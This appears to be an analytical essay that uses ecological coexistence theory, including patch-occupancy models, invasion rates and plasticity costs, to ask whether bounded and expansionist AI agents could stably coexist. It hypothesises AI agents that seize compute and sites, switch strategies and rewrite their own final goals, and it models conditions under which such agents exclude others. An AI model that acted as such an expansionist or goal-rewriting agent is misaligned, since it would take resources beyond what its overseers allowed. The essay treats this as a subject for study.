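# Strategy switching and goal rewriting as a test of stable coexistence: ecology's fixed traits and AI agents that can change theirs

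## What coexistence theory assumes about strategies

Coexistence theory is the part of ecology that studies how species competing for the same resources persist together. Many of its explanations rely on trade-offs, where being better at one task makes an organism worse at another. For example, a slow but strong competitor takes over any patch of ground it reaches, while a weaker species spreads fast and reaches empty patches first, so neither eliminates the other. Some people thinking about the future of artificial intelligence have applied this reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by acting on their own over many steps. On this view, agents with limited goals could defend what they have, as the strong competitor does, while agents that keep growing could take whatever is unclaimed, and each kind would keep a niche.

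The claim belongs to a wider discussion about whether a world with many powerful AI systems would become stable. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) compares the prospect of a single dominant AI with that of a fairly stable equilibrium in which many AIs partly compete and partly cooperate. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that mutually powerful agents can reach arrangements other than subjugation and eradication. The opposite intuition is that an agent that limits itself gives up resources, and any agent that drops the limit, by design or by accident, gains an advantage over those that keep it. Ecologists have a worked-out method for deciding between such intuitions when the competitors are species. They can often assume that a species cannot change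 its strategy, and whether the method carries over to AI agents depends on that assumption.

### Exclusion and the invasion rule

Competitive exclusion occurs when one type drives another out of a shared environment. If two species live off the same limited resource in the same way, the one with even a slight advantage eventually takes over. Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, treats this as a limit on how similar species can be and still coexist stably. Many natural communities look like counterexamples because they contain many species that seem to live alike. One explanation, neutral theory, is that these species are identical in every respect that matters. In this theory, their numbers drift at random until each dies out, new species and immigrants replace those lost, and nothing helps a species recover when it becomes rare. Finding two types together at one moment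 is therefore weak evidence of stable coexistence, because they may be drifting or one may be slowly losing. A census that found both cautious and acquisitive AI agents in use would be weak evidence for the same reason.

Stable coexistence is a stronger condition, in which two or more types persist together because each one increases when it becomes rare. Their numbers need not be steady. In a simulation Chesson presents of two species competing in a variable environment, both populations fluctuate, but each tends to recover whenever it falls to low density.

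To test for this, ecologists compute the invasion growth rate, the per-head growth rate of a type when it is rare and the others are at their usual abundance. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, define "rare" strictly as too few to affect the residents at all. With two types, A and B, ecologists let B settle alone, add a few A and see whether A's numbers grow. Then they swap the roles. If both types grow when rare, neither can vanish, because either would recover if it became scarce.

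The standard two-species model, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, makes the condition exact. Let N₁ and N₂ be the abundances of the two species, r₁ the growth rate of species 1 without any crowding, and α₁₂ the fraction by which each individual of species 2 reduces that growth. Species 1 then grows, per head, at the rate

r₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂).

Species 2, living alone, levels off at N₂ = 1/α₂₂. Substituting this value and N₁ = 0 into the formula gives species 1 an invasion growth rate of r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂). This rate is positive when α₁₂ < α₂₂, meaning that species 2 limits itself more than it limits species 1. Species 2 must also be able to invade species 1, which requires α₂₁ < α₁₁.

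With more than two types, the rule becomes less reliable. Song and colleagues point out that some communities persist even though one member could not return if it were lost, and that in others every species can invade but an invasion causes further extinctions. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, add that the general theory is an approximation for small environmental fluctuations whose statistics stay constant over time. An economy of AI agents in which models and prices change every few months does not meet those conditions well. An invasion calculation for such agents is best treated as a test of one pairing under stated conditions.

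### Niche differences and fitness differences

In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, Chesson sorted the causes of coexistence into two groups. Stabilising mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits its rival. They create niche differences. For example, if two species use different foods or suffer from different predators, crowding by one mainly harms its own members. Equalising mechanisms shrink the fitness difference, which is the gap in how well the species are adapted overall to their shared environment. In the consumer-resource model Chesson uses, a species' average fitness is the most it can harvest minus the intake it needs to replace itself, all divided by the sensitivity of its growth to changes in the resource.

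Chesson measures niche overlap on a scale from 0, where the species share nothing, to 1, where they share everything. Multiplying the overlap by the ratio of the resident's fitness to the newcomer's gives the pressure that the resident puts on the newcomer, relative to the pressure it puts on itself. If the overlap is 2/3 and the resident is 1.2 times as fit, the product is 0.8, and a rare newcomer still grows, at a fifth of its uncrowded rate. If the resident is 1.6 times as fit, the product is about 1.07, and the newcomer declines until it disappears. At this overlap, a rare newcomer can grow only if the fitness ratio is below 3/2. With complete overlap the limit falls to 1, so any fitness advantage lets the resident exclude the newcomer.

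Equalising mechanisms therefore cannot make coexistence stable by themselves. A predator that feeds mainly on the dominant species raises the intake that species needs to replace itself. This lowers the species' fitness and may bring the fitness ratio within the range that permits coexistence, but only if such a range exists. A flat tax on fast-growing AI agents would act in much the same way. If bounded and expansionist agents competed for exactly the same resources, the tax could delay exclusion or change which type is excluded, but it could not make coexistence stable.

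Song and colleagues show that in models that represent resources explicitly, niche and fitness differences almost always change together, in directions that depend on the details. So someone who argues that a feature gives bounded agents a niche also has to work out how it affects their fitness.

### Why there has to be a trade-off

In 1979 the ecologist Richard Law coined the term "Darwinian demon" for an imaginary organism that reproduces from birth, without limit, and never dies. Ecologists now use the term for any organism that is good at everything at once. A demon would not need its own niche, because it would have higher fitness than its competitors under every condition and would exclude them.

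Nature is full of species, so something must stop demons from arising, and trade-offs are the obvious candidate. Direct evidence for them is surprisingly hard to find. *About Darwinian Demons, varying winners and lost losers in phytoplankton*, a researcher's account of work on Lake Constance, describes how a group in Potsdam combined 21 years of samples with published measurements of the species' traits. Species that defended themselves better against grazing grew more slowly. The group found no demons, which would be high in both defence and growth rate, and no "losers", which would be low in both. Losers may well be physiologically possible but have been outcompeted, so their absence has a different explanation from that of the demons.

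In a laboratory experiment that began in 1988, researchers move about 1% of a population of *E. coli* each day into fresh medium containing a little glucose. Two types emerged and have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) explains this by two constraints in the cells' chemistry. Cells that grow faster on glucose excrete more acetate, and they take longer to start feeding on acetate once the glucose runs out. The fast type therefore leaves behind food that the slow type reaches first. The slow type gains when the fast type is common, because there is a lot of acetate. When the fast type is rare, there is little acetate, so its faster growth on glucose gives it the advantage.

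Mukherjee and colleagues then ended the coexistence in two ways. Adding plenty of acetate eliminated the fast type, and so did replacing glucose with glycerol, on which the cells excrete no acetate. They also note that a fast strain free of either constraint would drive out both existing types, but none has appeared. One of the two constraints matters for the comparison with AI because it concerns switching itself. A cell specialized for fast growth on one food is slow to change to another. An AI agent has no metabolism, so whatever prevents it from being good at both holding and expanding must have another source.

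Finding a trade-off does not establish stable coexistence either. *Evidence from Individual Inference for High-Dimensional Coexistence*, a study of forest trees, calls trade-offs necessary but not sufficient in models with only a few niche variables, because the species must also differ by enough, and a rough negative correlation between two abilities does not show that they do. Trade-offs can also change as species evolve. In the microbial experiments of *Dynamical trade-offs arise from antagonistic coevolution and decrease intraspecific diversity*, defence against predators reduced the bacteria's growth only slightly at first, but much more once the predators evolved in response.

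### Where the fixed trait enters

The coefficients α in the two-species formula are constants. An individual of species 1 competes as species 1 for its whole life, as do its offspring. This is a fixed heritable trait, meaning one that an individual keeps for life and passes to its offspring or copies. Yamamichi, Gibbs and Levine (2022), in *Integrating eco-evolutionary dynamics and modern coexistence theory*, note that community ecologists typically assume that evolution does not affect exclusion or coexistence on the time scale they study.

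Allowing traits to change can turn predicted exclusion into coexistence, or coexistence into exclusion. Yamamichi and colleagues keep the invasion rule but calculate each coefficient after the species have adapted to the resident's presence. This requires evolution fast enough for current abundances to determine the traits. They discuss cases in which two evolving species coexist in a cycle, although a calculation with fixed traits would predict exclusion at every point in the cycle. *Understanding trait-based coexistence from ecological first principles*, a conference abstract, reports that model plants under variable rainfall coexist while their traits stay constant, but are excluded by intermediate strategies once small mutations can occur. In another model, which assumed a physiological link between a leaf's weight and its lifespan, coexistence persisted under evolution.

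All of this change happens through births and deaths. Phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions, is quicker. For example, a plant may grow taller in shade. In *Phenotypic Plasticity and Species Coexistence* (2016), Turcotte and Levine found contradictory claims about how plasticity affects coexistence, and almost no studies that had measured its effects on niche and fitness differences together.

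A similar restriction can be built into software. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), AI learners compete across a range of conditions and divide them into niches, which the paper compares to competitive exclusion. Only the winner of each round learns, and the losers cannot copy its improvement. According to the paper, this rule keeps the learners from converging on one strategy. Deployed agents have no such restriction unless someone imposes one.

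### Agents that can change

Describing AI agents, unlike describing plants, requires distinguishing final goals from strategies. An agent's final goal is what it pursues as an end in itself, and its strategy is how it pursues that goal. An agent whose final goal is to keep one archive readable for fifty years might run quietly on two servers, or it might pursue the same goal by buying up data centres to make the archive safer.

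A bounded agent is one that can meet its goal with limited resources, scope or time. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* uses the word in a related sense, applying it to impact, and starts from a description of AI alignment as the problem of handling impact of unknown, "unbounded" size. An expansionist agent is one that keeps acquiring resources or territory, whether as its goal or as a means. An agent can be both bounded and expansionist under these definitions. The archive agent that buys data centres has a bounded goal but expands to meet it, so an analogy that treats the two kinds as separate species fits it poorly.

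A switcher is a type whose individuals can change strategy within their lifetime. A lineage is a line of descendants or copies that carry the same heritable traits or goals. For AI, this can mean instances that share model weights and infrastructure, as in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026). A lineage of switchers may keep its goal for many generations while its members change their behaviour from week to week.

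How much the assumption of fixed traits matters depends on how quickly populations adapt. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that start out alike but adjust to a changed environment in different ways. If inherited behaviour is fixed, a population adapts only as better-suited individuals leave more descendants, which can take arbitrarily long when such individuals are rare at the start. Populations adapt faster if their members learn effectively enough and pass on what they learn, and faster still if their members also generate and test variants of themselves. Coexistence models with constant coefficients leave out both kinds of learner.

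Offspring may not even resemble their parents. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects that advanced AIs may design successors that have little in common with them after a single generation. An invasion growth rate for "the bounded lineage" has a clear meaning only if most descendants of bounded agents are also bounded.

Judging the claim about bounded and expansionist agents requires answering four questions in order. The first is what an agent loses by being good at expansion. If it loses nothing, the expansionist agent is a demon and the inquiry can stop. If there is a real loss, the second question is which agents can switch between the strategies, how fast, and what they give up by switching. An agent that can switch at once and gives up little may escape the trade-off that was supposed to protect the others. The third question is whether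 both strategies persist after the switching, or both lineages, or only one lineage that uses whichever strategy works better. The fourth is whether goals can change too. An agent might rewrite its own final goal, in which case a lineage that began as bounded could survive without remaining bounded.

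## Stating the fixed-trait case as a model

In what ecologists call the competition–colonisation trade-off, the stronger competitor colonises more slowly than the weaker one. When the trade-off is written as equations, only some pairs with these opposite strengths can coexist, although the verbal description suggests that any such pair could.

*Models Suggesting Field Experiments to Test Two Hypotheses Explaining Successional Diversity* (Pacala and Rees, 1998) describes one such case, in old fields at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. Ragweed, an annual that grows fast and makes many seeds, fills a field after ploughing. Little bluestem, a slow-growing perennial grass, arrives later and lowers the nitrogen in the soil until ragweed cannot survive there, so ragweed needs newly disturbed ground to persist.

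Levins and Culver (1971), in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*, modeled a region of identical patches. Local populations die out and colonists found new ones, so some patches are empty even when there is only one species, and a second species can live in them. In their equations, a competitor makes the other species' local populations die out faster or makes it harder for that species to settle. Alan Hastings in 1980 and Tilman (1994), in *Competition and biodiversity in spatially structured habitats*, developed the version that most ecologists now use, in which the stronger species takes over any patch it reaches.

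### The two equations

Imagine a very large number of identical sites, each either empty or held by one type. Type 1 is the strong competitor and type 2 is the coloniser. They hold fractions p₁ and p₂ of the sites. The colonisation rates c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of new sites that each occupied site would win per year if every site were open to it. Disturbance clears occupied sites at the rate m, which is the same for both types. Then

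dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

In the first equation, c₁p₁ is the rate at which type 1 sends out colonists. A fraction 1 − p₁ of them land on sites that type 1 does not already hold, and they take those sites even if type 2 occupies them. The term mp₁ is the loss to disturbance. Type 2 sends out colonists at the rate c₂p₂, but they succeed only on empty sites, which make up a fraction 1 − p₁ − p₂ of the total. Type 2 loses sites to disturbance (mp₂) and to arriving type 1 colonists (c₁p₁p₂).

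Type 2 does not appear in the first equation, so type 1 grows exactly as it would alone. It stops growing when c₁(1 − p₁) = m, which gives its equilibrium share:

p₁* = 1 − m/c₁

This is positive if c₁ is greater than m. Now add a few individuals of type 2. Their invasion growth rate is c₂(1 − p₁*) − m − c₁p₁*. Since 1 − p₁* equals m/c₁ and c₁p₁* equals c₁ − m, the rate simplifies to c₂m/c₁ − c₁. It is positive when

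c₂ > c₁²/m

In the opposite test, a rare type 1 grows at the rate c₁ − m no matter how common type 2 is. Both types therefore increase when rare if c₁ > m and c₂ > c₁²/m. Setting the second equation to zero gives type 2's equilibrium share, p₂* = m/c₁ − c₁/c₂. Pacala and Rees, citing Hastings's analysis, note that this equilibrium is globally stable, so any starting mixture of the two types ends up there.

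Suppose m = 0.1, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.8. Type 1 settles at half of the sites. Type 2 needs a colonisation rate above 0.4 to persist, and at 0.8 it grows at 0.2 per year when rare. It settles at a quarter of the sites, and the last quarter stays empty. Type 1 keeps a site for ten years on average, and type 2 for only five, because type 2 loses sites to type 1 as often as to disturbance.

If c₂ is 0.3 instead, type 2 shrinks by 0.05 per year when rare, and type 1 excludes it. This happens even though type 2 colonises faster and would hold two-thirds of the sites on its own, compared with half for type 1. To coexist with type 1, type 2 must colonise more than c₁/m times as fast, and c₁/m is 2 in this example. If c₁ were 0.5, type 1 would hold 80% of the sites and type 2 would have to colonise more than five times as fast.

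Coexistence also depends on m, the rate at which sites fall empty. A change in m affects both types equally but can eliminate either one. With c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.8, both types persist only while m is between 0.05 and 0.2. Below that range, type 1 occupies so many sites that type 2, the coloniser, cannot find enough empty ones. Above it, type 1 cannot replace its losses and disappears.

### What could show that the model is wrong

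Counting how many sites each type holds cannot refute the model. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025) prove in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies* that, for any set of abundances and any ranking of the competitors, some set of colonisation rates produces exactly those abundances. For example, if one type holds half of the sites, another holds a quarter, and m = 0.1, then colonisation rates of 0.2 and 0.8 fit if the more common type is the stronger competitor. If the rarer type is stronger, rates of about 0.13 and 0.53 fit equally well. A test of the model has to measure how fast each type spreads and which one wins when they meet.

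Early trends can also mislead an observer about which species will end up more abundant. When Pacala and Rees ran the model with both species rare at the start, the coloniser dominated at first and the strong competitor overtook it later. With the numbers above, the coloniser initially grows at 0.7 per year and the strong competitor at 0.1.

Pacala and Rees propose testing the model in the field by sowing seeds of both species everywhere. If the weaker competitor survives only by reaching sites first, it should disappear, because the stronger one now reaches every site. If it persists, something else is protecting it. For instance, it may grow and reproduce quickly before the stronger species excludes it. *Coexistence and Relative Abundance in Annual Plant Assemblages* (Levine and Rees, 2002) cites an experiment on annual plants in which the small-seeded species persisted after such a treatment.

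### Weaknesses of the fixed-trait model

Type 1 wins every encounter in this model, however slight its advantage, and type 2 does it no harm. Buttel, Durrett and Levin (2002), in *Competition and Species Packing in Patchy Environments*, attribute the model's capacity for unlimited coexisting species to this strict ranking, constant parameters and instant takeover. Adler and Mosquera (2000), in *Is Space Necessary?*, studied a related trade-off between competitive ability and mortality. They found that most of the coexistence disappears if a small difference in the trait brings only a small competitive advantage. They also argue that chance differences between sites and arrival times would blur any sharp ranking in nature.

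Levine and Rees tested the strict ranking with trade-offs measured in real plants. Annuals with large seeds produce fewer of them, but their seedlings compete better. In thousands of simulations based on these relationships, the simplest version of their model never produced stable coexistence. In that version, small-seeded plants did some harm to large-seeded ones and could displace a stronger competitor if there were enough of them. When Levine and Rees made competition completely one-sided, an average of 6.4 species coexisted. Even then, the best competitor had to be barely viable, producing about 1.1 germinating seeds per plant.

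Levine and Rees also objected that the model made the best competitors the most common species, whereas in the field they are usually the rarest. The proof by Hastings and colleagues weakens that objection, because suitable colonisation rates can produce either pattern. The proof does not affect the evidence that competition between these plants works in both directions.

How narrow the conditions for coexistence are depends on the question the model is used to answer. In the simulations of *Trait plasticity alters the range of possible coexistence conditions* (2020), the classic trade-off allowed coexistence only in narrow ranges of conditions, which widened when plants could adjust their traits. Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic result in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*. They drew large pools of species with random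 colonisation rates, made slower colonisers always the stronger competitors, and found that almost exactly half of each pool persisted. A species that obeyed the trade-off perfectly therefore had only about an even chance of surviving.

The model also assumes that newcomers can evict occupants. Aguirre, Capitán and Alonso (2026), in *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities*, consider this plausible for some grassland plants and sea squirts, but negligible in tropical forests, where a seed does not push out a grown tree. Yu and Wilson, in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, show that if adults are safe from seeds and young plants compete only for the places of those that die, the trade-off cannot produce coexistence by itself, but it can if the density of sites also varies from place to place. Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues, in *Coexistence in a metacommunity*,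 relaxed both the strict ranking and the rule on eviction. A looser ranking made coexistence less likely, and giving occupants some protection limited how different the species could be. Miller and colleagues interpret these results more favourably, noting that some protection for occupants can help coexistence when the ranking is loose.

In pines, the trade-off between competition and colonisation has been found among species but not within them. Wyse and Hulme (2022), in *Competition–colonisation trade‐offs are found among but not within wind‐dispersed Pinus species*, studied six pine species with a wide range of seed weights. They measured how well seedlings established and how fast seeds fell, since slower-falling seeds can drift further on the wind. Species with heavier, faster-falling seeds had seedlings that emerged and survived better, as the trade-off predicts. Within each species,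 seedling establishment was unrelated to falling speed. A related study, *Limited evidence for a consistent seed mass-dispersal trade-off in wind-dispersed pines*, found that most of the variation in falling speed occurs among the seeds of a single tree.

Coexistence between pine species depends on a trade-off between species. Once individuals can switch strategies, what matters is how much an individual would lose by moving towards the other strategy. The pine results show that this loss cannot be inferred from a comparison between species. They do not show that there is no loss, because seeds presumably differ less within a species than between species, and a small loss would be hard to detect.

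Strict ranking also causes problems once traits can evolve. *Competition-Colonization Trade-Offs, Competitive Uncertainty, and the Evolutionary Assembly of Species* (Pillai and Guichard, 2012) cites earlier work which found that strict ranking probably leads to runaway evolution in which every species drives itself extinct. The equations suggest that this happens because a mutant that competes slightly better but spreads slightly more slowly than its parents can always invade, and the parents don't spread fast enough to survive alongside it. Each replacement lowers the colonisation rate, until it barely exceeds the rate of disturbance and chance events can wipe out the species. Pillai and Guichard obtained stable communities by making the outcome of contests uncertain.

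### Reading the model as a claim about agents

To apply the model to AI agents, let a site be anything that one agent can hold and others want, such as a block of computing capacity or a customer's account. Disturbance is whatever frees a site, such as a contract ending or an operator shutting an agent down. The bounded agent is the strong competitor, which holds its sites, and the expansionist is the coloniser. In the model, the two can coexist only if sites keep falling vacant, bounded agents are slow to fill them, expansionists are more than c₁/m times as fast, and bounded agents win whenever the two meet.

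To meet that last condition, a bounded agent must do more than hold its own sites, because the strong competitor in the model also seizes the coloniser's. Suppose that bounded agents only defend, so that both types can take only empty sites. Each type then grows only while the empty fraction is larger than m divided by its colonisation rate. With the numbers used above, bounded agents grow only while more than half of the sites are empty, and expansionists grow while more than an eighth are. The expansionists keep growing until an eighth is left, by which point the bounded agents are losing sites faster than they can replace them, so they disappear without ever losing a contest for a site.

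With perfect defence, however, a bounded agent would never lose a site, so it could keep its share forever without seeking new ones, whatever the expansionists did. This falls short of stable coexistence, because bounded agents that did lose sites would have no tendency to win them back. It may still be what people have in mind when they expect the two kinds of agent to live side by side.

The mapping leaves out the goal too. Type 1 takes every site it can reach and stops at half of the landscape only because it spreads slowly, whereas a bounded agent might stop because it has enough. The model also fixes the ranking in advance, so holding more sites never makes a type stronger. Expanding might make an AI agent stronger, since it could use what it gains to build better defences or to attack. The annual plants that displaced stronger competitors by force of numbers are a mild version of the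 same problem.

The most serious omission is an expansionist that is also the stronger competitor. If it has the colonisation rate of 0.8 and wins every contest, it takes the place of type 1 in the equations and holds 87.5% of the sites. A bounded type would need a colonisation rate above 6.4 to invade, and with its rate of 0.2 it declines by 0.775 per year. Whenever the expansionist can survive alone, the threshold c²/m is higher than its own colonisation rate c, so no type that colonises more slowly can invade.

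Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, simulated communities of 20 species that coexisted through a trade-off. They then let one species escape it by giving that species an outside supply of seeds, as gardeners and farmers do for plants they introduce. In one community, the favoured species ranked tenth as a competitor. As its seed supply rose, this species drove three, then five, then seven of the ten weaker species extinct, but did not affect the nine stronger ones. If this result applies to AI agents, outside funding for copies would not by itself let an expansionist exclude bounded agents that beat it in every contest, and the expansionist would also have to become the stronger competitor.

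Catford and colleagues also describe how plants that leave their pests and diseases behind may live longer, produce more seed and compete better, all at the same time. Most introduced species never become dominant, so this advantage does not guarantee success. For an AI agent, extra computing power could plausibly both speed up copying and help it win contests. If expansion brings in that power without reducing the agent's competitive strength, there is no trade-off, and the claim fails even if no agent switches strategy.

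## Testing whether a type that can switch invades

An agent that can switch strategy might escape the trade-off by spreading like a coloniser and then defending each site like a strong competitor. Whether it can invade the established types depends on how much the ability to switch slows it down, how well it performs after switching, and how long the switch takes.

### A third type in the patch model

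Add to the two-type model a switcher that holds a share pS of the sites and colonises at the rate cS. Once settled, it holds its site as well as type 1, the strong competitor. Neither of them can evict the other, but both take sites from type 2, the pure coloniser. *Competition colonization trade-off*, a short derivation of the general model, has an equation for any number of types, with a separate probability for each pair that an intruder displaces an owner. With that probability at 0 between type 1 and the switcher, and at 1 when either of them lands on type 2, the equations become

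dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁ − pS) − mp₁

dpS/dt = cS pS(1 − p₁ − pS) − m pS

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − pS − p₂) − mp₂ − (c₁p₁ + cS pS)p₂

Before the switcher arrives, type 1 leaves a fraction m/c₁ of the sites open to it, counting those that type 2 occupies. A rare switcher therefore grows at the rate cS m/c₁ − m, which is positive when

cS > c₁

As the switcher spreads, the open fraction falls towards m/cS. This is below m/c₁, the minimum type 1 needs to replace its losses, so type 1 declines until it disappears. The two types cannot coexist because they need the same sites and hold them equally well, so the one that colonizes faster replaces the other. Letting them evict each other with equal odds changes the pace of replacement but not the threshold.

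The switcher now stands where type 1 stood in the original model, with cS in place of c₁. The pure coloniser survives only if

c₂ > cS²/m

To put numbers on this, let the switching cost be the share of the coloniser's speed that the switcher gives up, 1 − cS/c₂. With m = 0.1, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.8 as before, four values of the cost give these results:

| Switching cost | cS | Switcher's growth per year when rare | Final shares of sites |
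|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.02 | strong competitor 50%, coloniser 25% |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.02 | switcher 58%, coloniser 12% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | switcher 75% |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.30 | switcher 87.5% |

If the switcher's penalty is above 75%, it spreads more slowly than the strong competitor and fails to invade. Between about 65% and 75%, it replaces the strong competitor and coexists stably with the coloniser. An observer who only counted types would miss this change, because there are still two. Below about 65%, the switcher excludes both original types.

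If a switcher gives up nothing for the ability to switch, it is the expansionist that wins every contest. A modeler can easily assume this by accident, by describing an agent as able to follow either strategy without considering what it gives up for that ability. The conclusion that the agent takes over then follows from that omission.

The lower threshold depends on m, the rate at which sites fall vacant, because the coloniser survives only if the switcher is slower than √(mc₂). If m rises to 0.15, the coloniser can survive alongside a switcher that gives up as little as 57% of its speed. If m falls to 0.06, the coloniser survives only if the switcher gives up at least 73%, so almost any switcher that can invade eliminates both of the other types.

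This extension is an illustration, not a published result, and the percentages hold only for these values of m, c₁ and c₂. It keeps the two-type model's assumptions about sites, colonists and disturbance, and adds others. The switcher changes at once, never misjudges a site, and has slower spreading as its only disadvantage. Its offspring are all switchers, and the other types cannot learn to switch. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. For example, if the ability to switch also made an agent lose sites faster, at a rate mS, it could invade only if cS/mS were greater than c₁/m. If the switcher's loss rate rose from 0.1 to 0.12, the largest reduction in spreading rate at which it could still invade would fall from 75% to 70%.

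Published models give different results. In *Trait plasticity alters the range of possible coexistence conditions*, plasticity made coexistence easier, so exclusion by a switcher depends on the assumptions above. Sultan and Spencer (2002), in *Metapopulation Structure Favors Plasticity over Local Adaptation*, modelled competition between one plastic type and specialists for each of two environments, on sites linked by migration. Migration favoured the plastic type, which could take over even if its responses were sometimes wrong. In *Phenotypic plasticity opposes species invasions by altering fitness surface*, plasticity helps an invader displace residents, but plastic residents are harder to invade, even for plastic invaders. The patch model has a simple version of this effect. Once a switcher is established, a newcomer that holds sites equally well needs a colonisation rate above cS instead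 of c₁.

### Measuring what the ability to switch costs

The switching cost compares a switcher that is spreading with a pure coloniser that is also spreading. It is separate from the difference between spreading and holding. Murren, Auld and colleagues (2015), in *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity*, explain the distinction with water fleas, which can grow a spine on the head when they detect predators. One hypothetical genotype always grows a short spine, another always grows a long one, and a plastic one grows whichever suits the conditions. Without predators, the long-spined genotype does worse than the short-spined one because it wastes effort on armour. Murren and colleagues call this a cost of phenotype. There is a cost of plasticity if the plastic genotype does worse than the fixed long-spined one when both grow the same long spine.

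To measure how much the ability to switch strategies disadvantages an AI agent, one would run two agents on the same strategy, with only one able to change it. Comparing a fast expander with a careful defender instead measures the disadvantage of a particular strategy.

The standard list of the costs of plasticity comes from a 1998 paper by DeWitt, Sih and Wilson. They separated costs, which reduce fitness even when a plastic organism produces the right trait, from limits, which prevent it from doing so. Their costs include maintaining the sensory and control systems, gathering information, producing the trait, unstable development, and genetic side effects. *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* notes, for example, that plants that respond to the gas ethylene have to make receptor proteins that an insensitive plant could do without.

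Some of these disadvantages may affect an organism all the time, and others only while it is changing. Menge, Ballantyne and Weitz (2011), in *Dynamics of nutrient uptake strategies*, give each kind its own term in a model of plants that divide their effort between two nutrients. A plastic plant's death rate has a baseline, a term that always applies and rises with the plant's maximum speed of change, and a further term proportional to how fast it is currently changing. Any plant, plastic or fixed, also grows more slowly if the way it divides its effort doesn't match the soil.

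In a steady environment, the plastic plant stops changing, but its ability to change still raises its death rate. It can invade only if its better allocation outweighs those extra deaths. Suppose the best allocation to the scarcer nutrient is 50% of the plant's effort and the fixed type gives it 40%. The plastic type then grows 1.25 times as fast as the fixed type, and it can invade if its ability to change adds less than 25% to the baseline death rate. If the fixed type already has the best allocation, any such addition keeps the plastic type out. Menge and colleagues found no parameter values at which the two types coexisted in a steady environment, although they did not prove that none exist.

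Biologists have mostly found little evidence that plasticity is costly in real organisms. Murren and colleagues discuss a survey of 536 tests in which 262 coefficients were positive, 262 were negative and 12 were zero, the balance expected if plasticity had no effect on fitness. About a fifth of the tests were significant in each direction, which is more than chance should produce. Murren and colleagues suggest that unpublished null results, small samples and repeated tests on related traits may explain the surplus of significant results. A review of plant studies, cited by Menge and colleagues, found costs in 27 of 207 analyses (13%).

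Long experiments with microbes allow a different kind of test, because selection should remove an unused ability that reduces fitness. Murren and colleagues describe one in which *Bacillus subtilis* lived for 6,000 generations without needing to form spores. All five populations lost the ability, but in four of them the researchers could not detect that keeping it reduced fitness, and mutations that accumulated through disuse were enough to explain the loss.

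These methods may still miss real fitness losses from plasticity. Biologists usually raise the same genotypes in two environments and ask whether the more plastic ones, whose traits change more, have lower fitness. But De Lisle and Rowe (2023) point out in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* that an individual in good condition, with plenty of resources, may be able to support both more plasticity and more offspring. Suppose that plasticity rises one for one with condition, that each unit of condition adds 0.3 to fitness, and that each unit of plasticity subtracts 0.2. Fitness then rises by 0.1 with each unit of plasticity, so plasticity appears to increase fitness even though it reduces it. A comparison of AI agents could go wrong in the same way if the most adaptable agents also had the most computing power.

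Researchers have also mostly looked for costs in traits that are already very plastic. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XI* argues that costs should be lowest in these traits, because plasticity is more likely to evolve when its costs are low. In its simulations, even fairly low costs worked against plasticity. So the small measured values may be a poor guide to the costs of abilities that did not evolve.

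Murren and colleagues expect the machinery for plasticity to reduce fitness negligibly in most organisms, with learning as a likely exception. An animal that learns spends time and energy trying behaviour that turns out to be wrong, and it may need a large brain that takes resources away from reproduction. AI agents also learn, so the small fitness losses found in plants are a poor guide to theirs. However, a switcher in the patch model can lose 60% of its speed and still exclude both rivals. The surveys measure effects on fitness rather than spreading rates, so their numbers do not convert directly, but they offer little support for a loss large enough to let the fixed types persist.

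### Bad cues, commitment and second-best performance

If the ability to change usually reduces fitness only slightly, that reduction alone is unlikely to explain why organisms are not good at everything. The other possible explanation is that the ability has limits, which affect the model in different ways.

A plastic organism relies on cues, which can be wrong. If a switcher that misreads a new site fails to establish there, its effective colonisation rate is cS multiplied by the share of sites it reads correctly. This rate must stay above 0.2 for the switcher to invade. A switcher with cS = 0.24 must therefore misread fewer than one site in six, while one with cS = 0.4 can misread almost half. So unreliable cues matter most for switchers whose colonisation rate is already greatly reduced by the ability to switch. Unreliable cues may also favour a mixture of responses. Murren and colleagues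 cite simulations in which unreliable signals led to populations where only some individuals respond to the signal.

Some changes are irreversible. As it develops, the roundworm *Pristionchus pacificus* permanently acquires either a wide mouth with two teeth, which lets it eat other worms, or a narrow mouth with one tooth for eating bacteria. This irreversibility would not stop the switcher in the patch model, because each colonist has to change only once, from spreading to holding, and its offspring start afresh. It becomes a handicap when conditions change again after the organism has changed.

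Experimenters can test whether an organism has committed itself. Sadeh, Truskanov and colleagues (2011), in *Compensatory Development and Costs of Plasticity*, studied fire salamander larvae, which live in pools that may dry up. They varied when the larvae received cues that their pool would dry and whether later cues contradicted earlier ones, to find out if only young larvae can adjust their rate of development. An equivalent test for a software agent would give it a reason to expand, let it start expanding, and then withdraw the reason.

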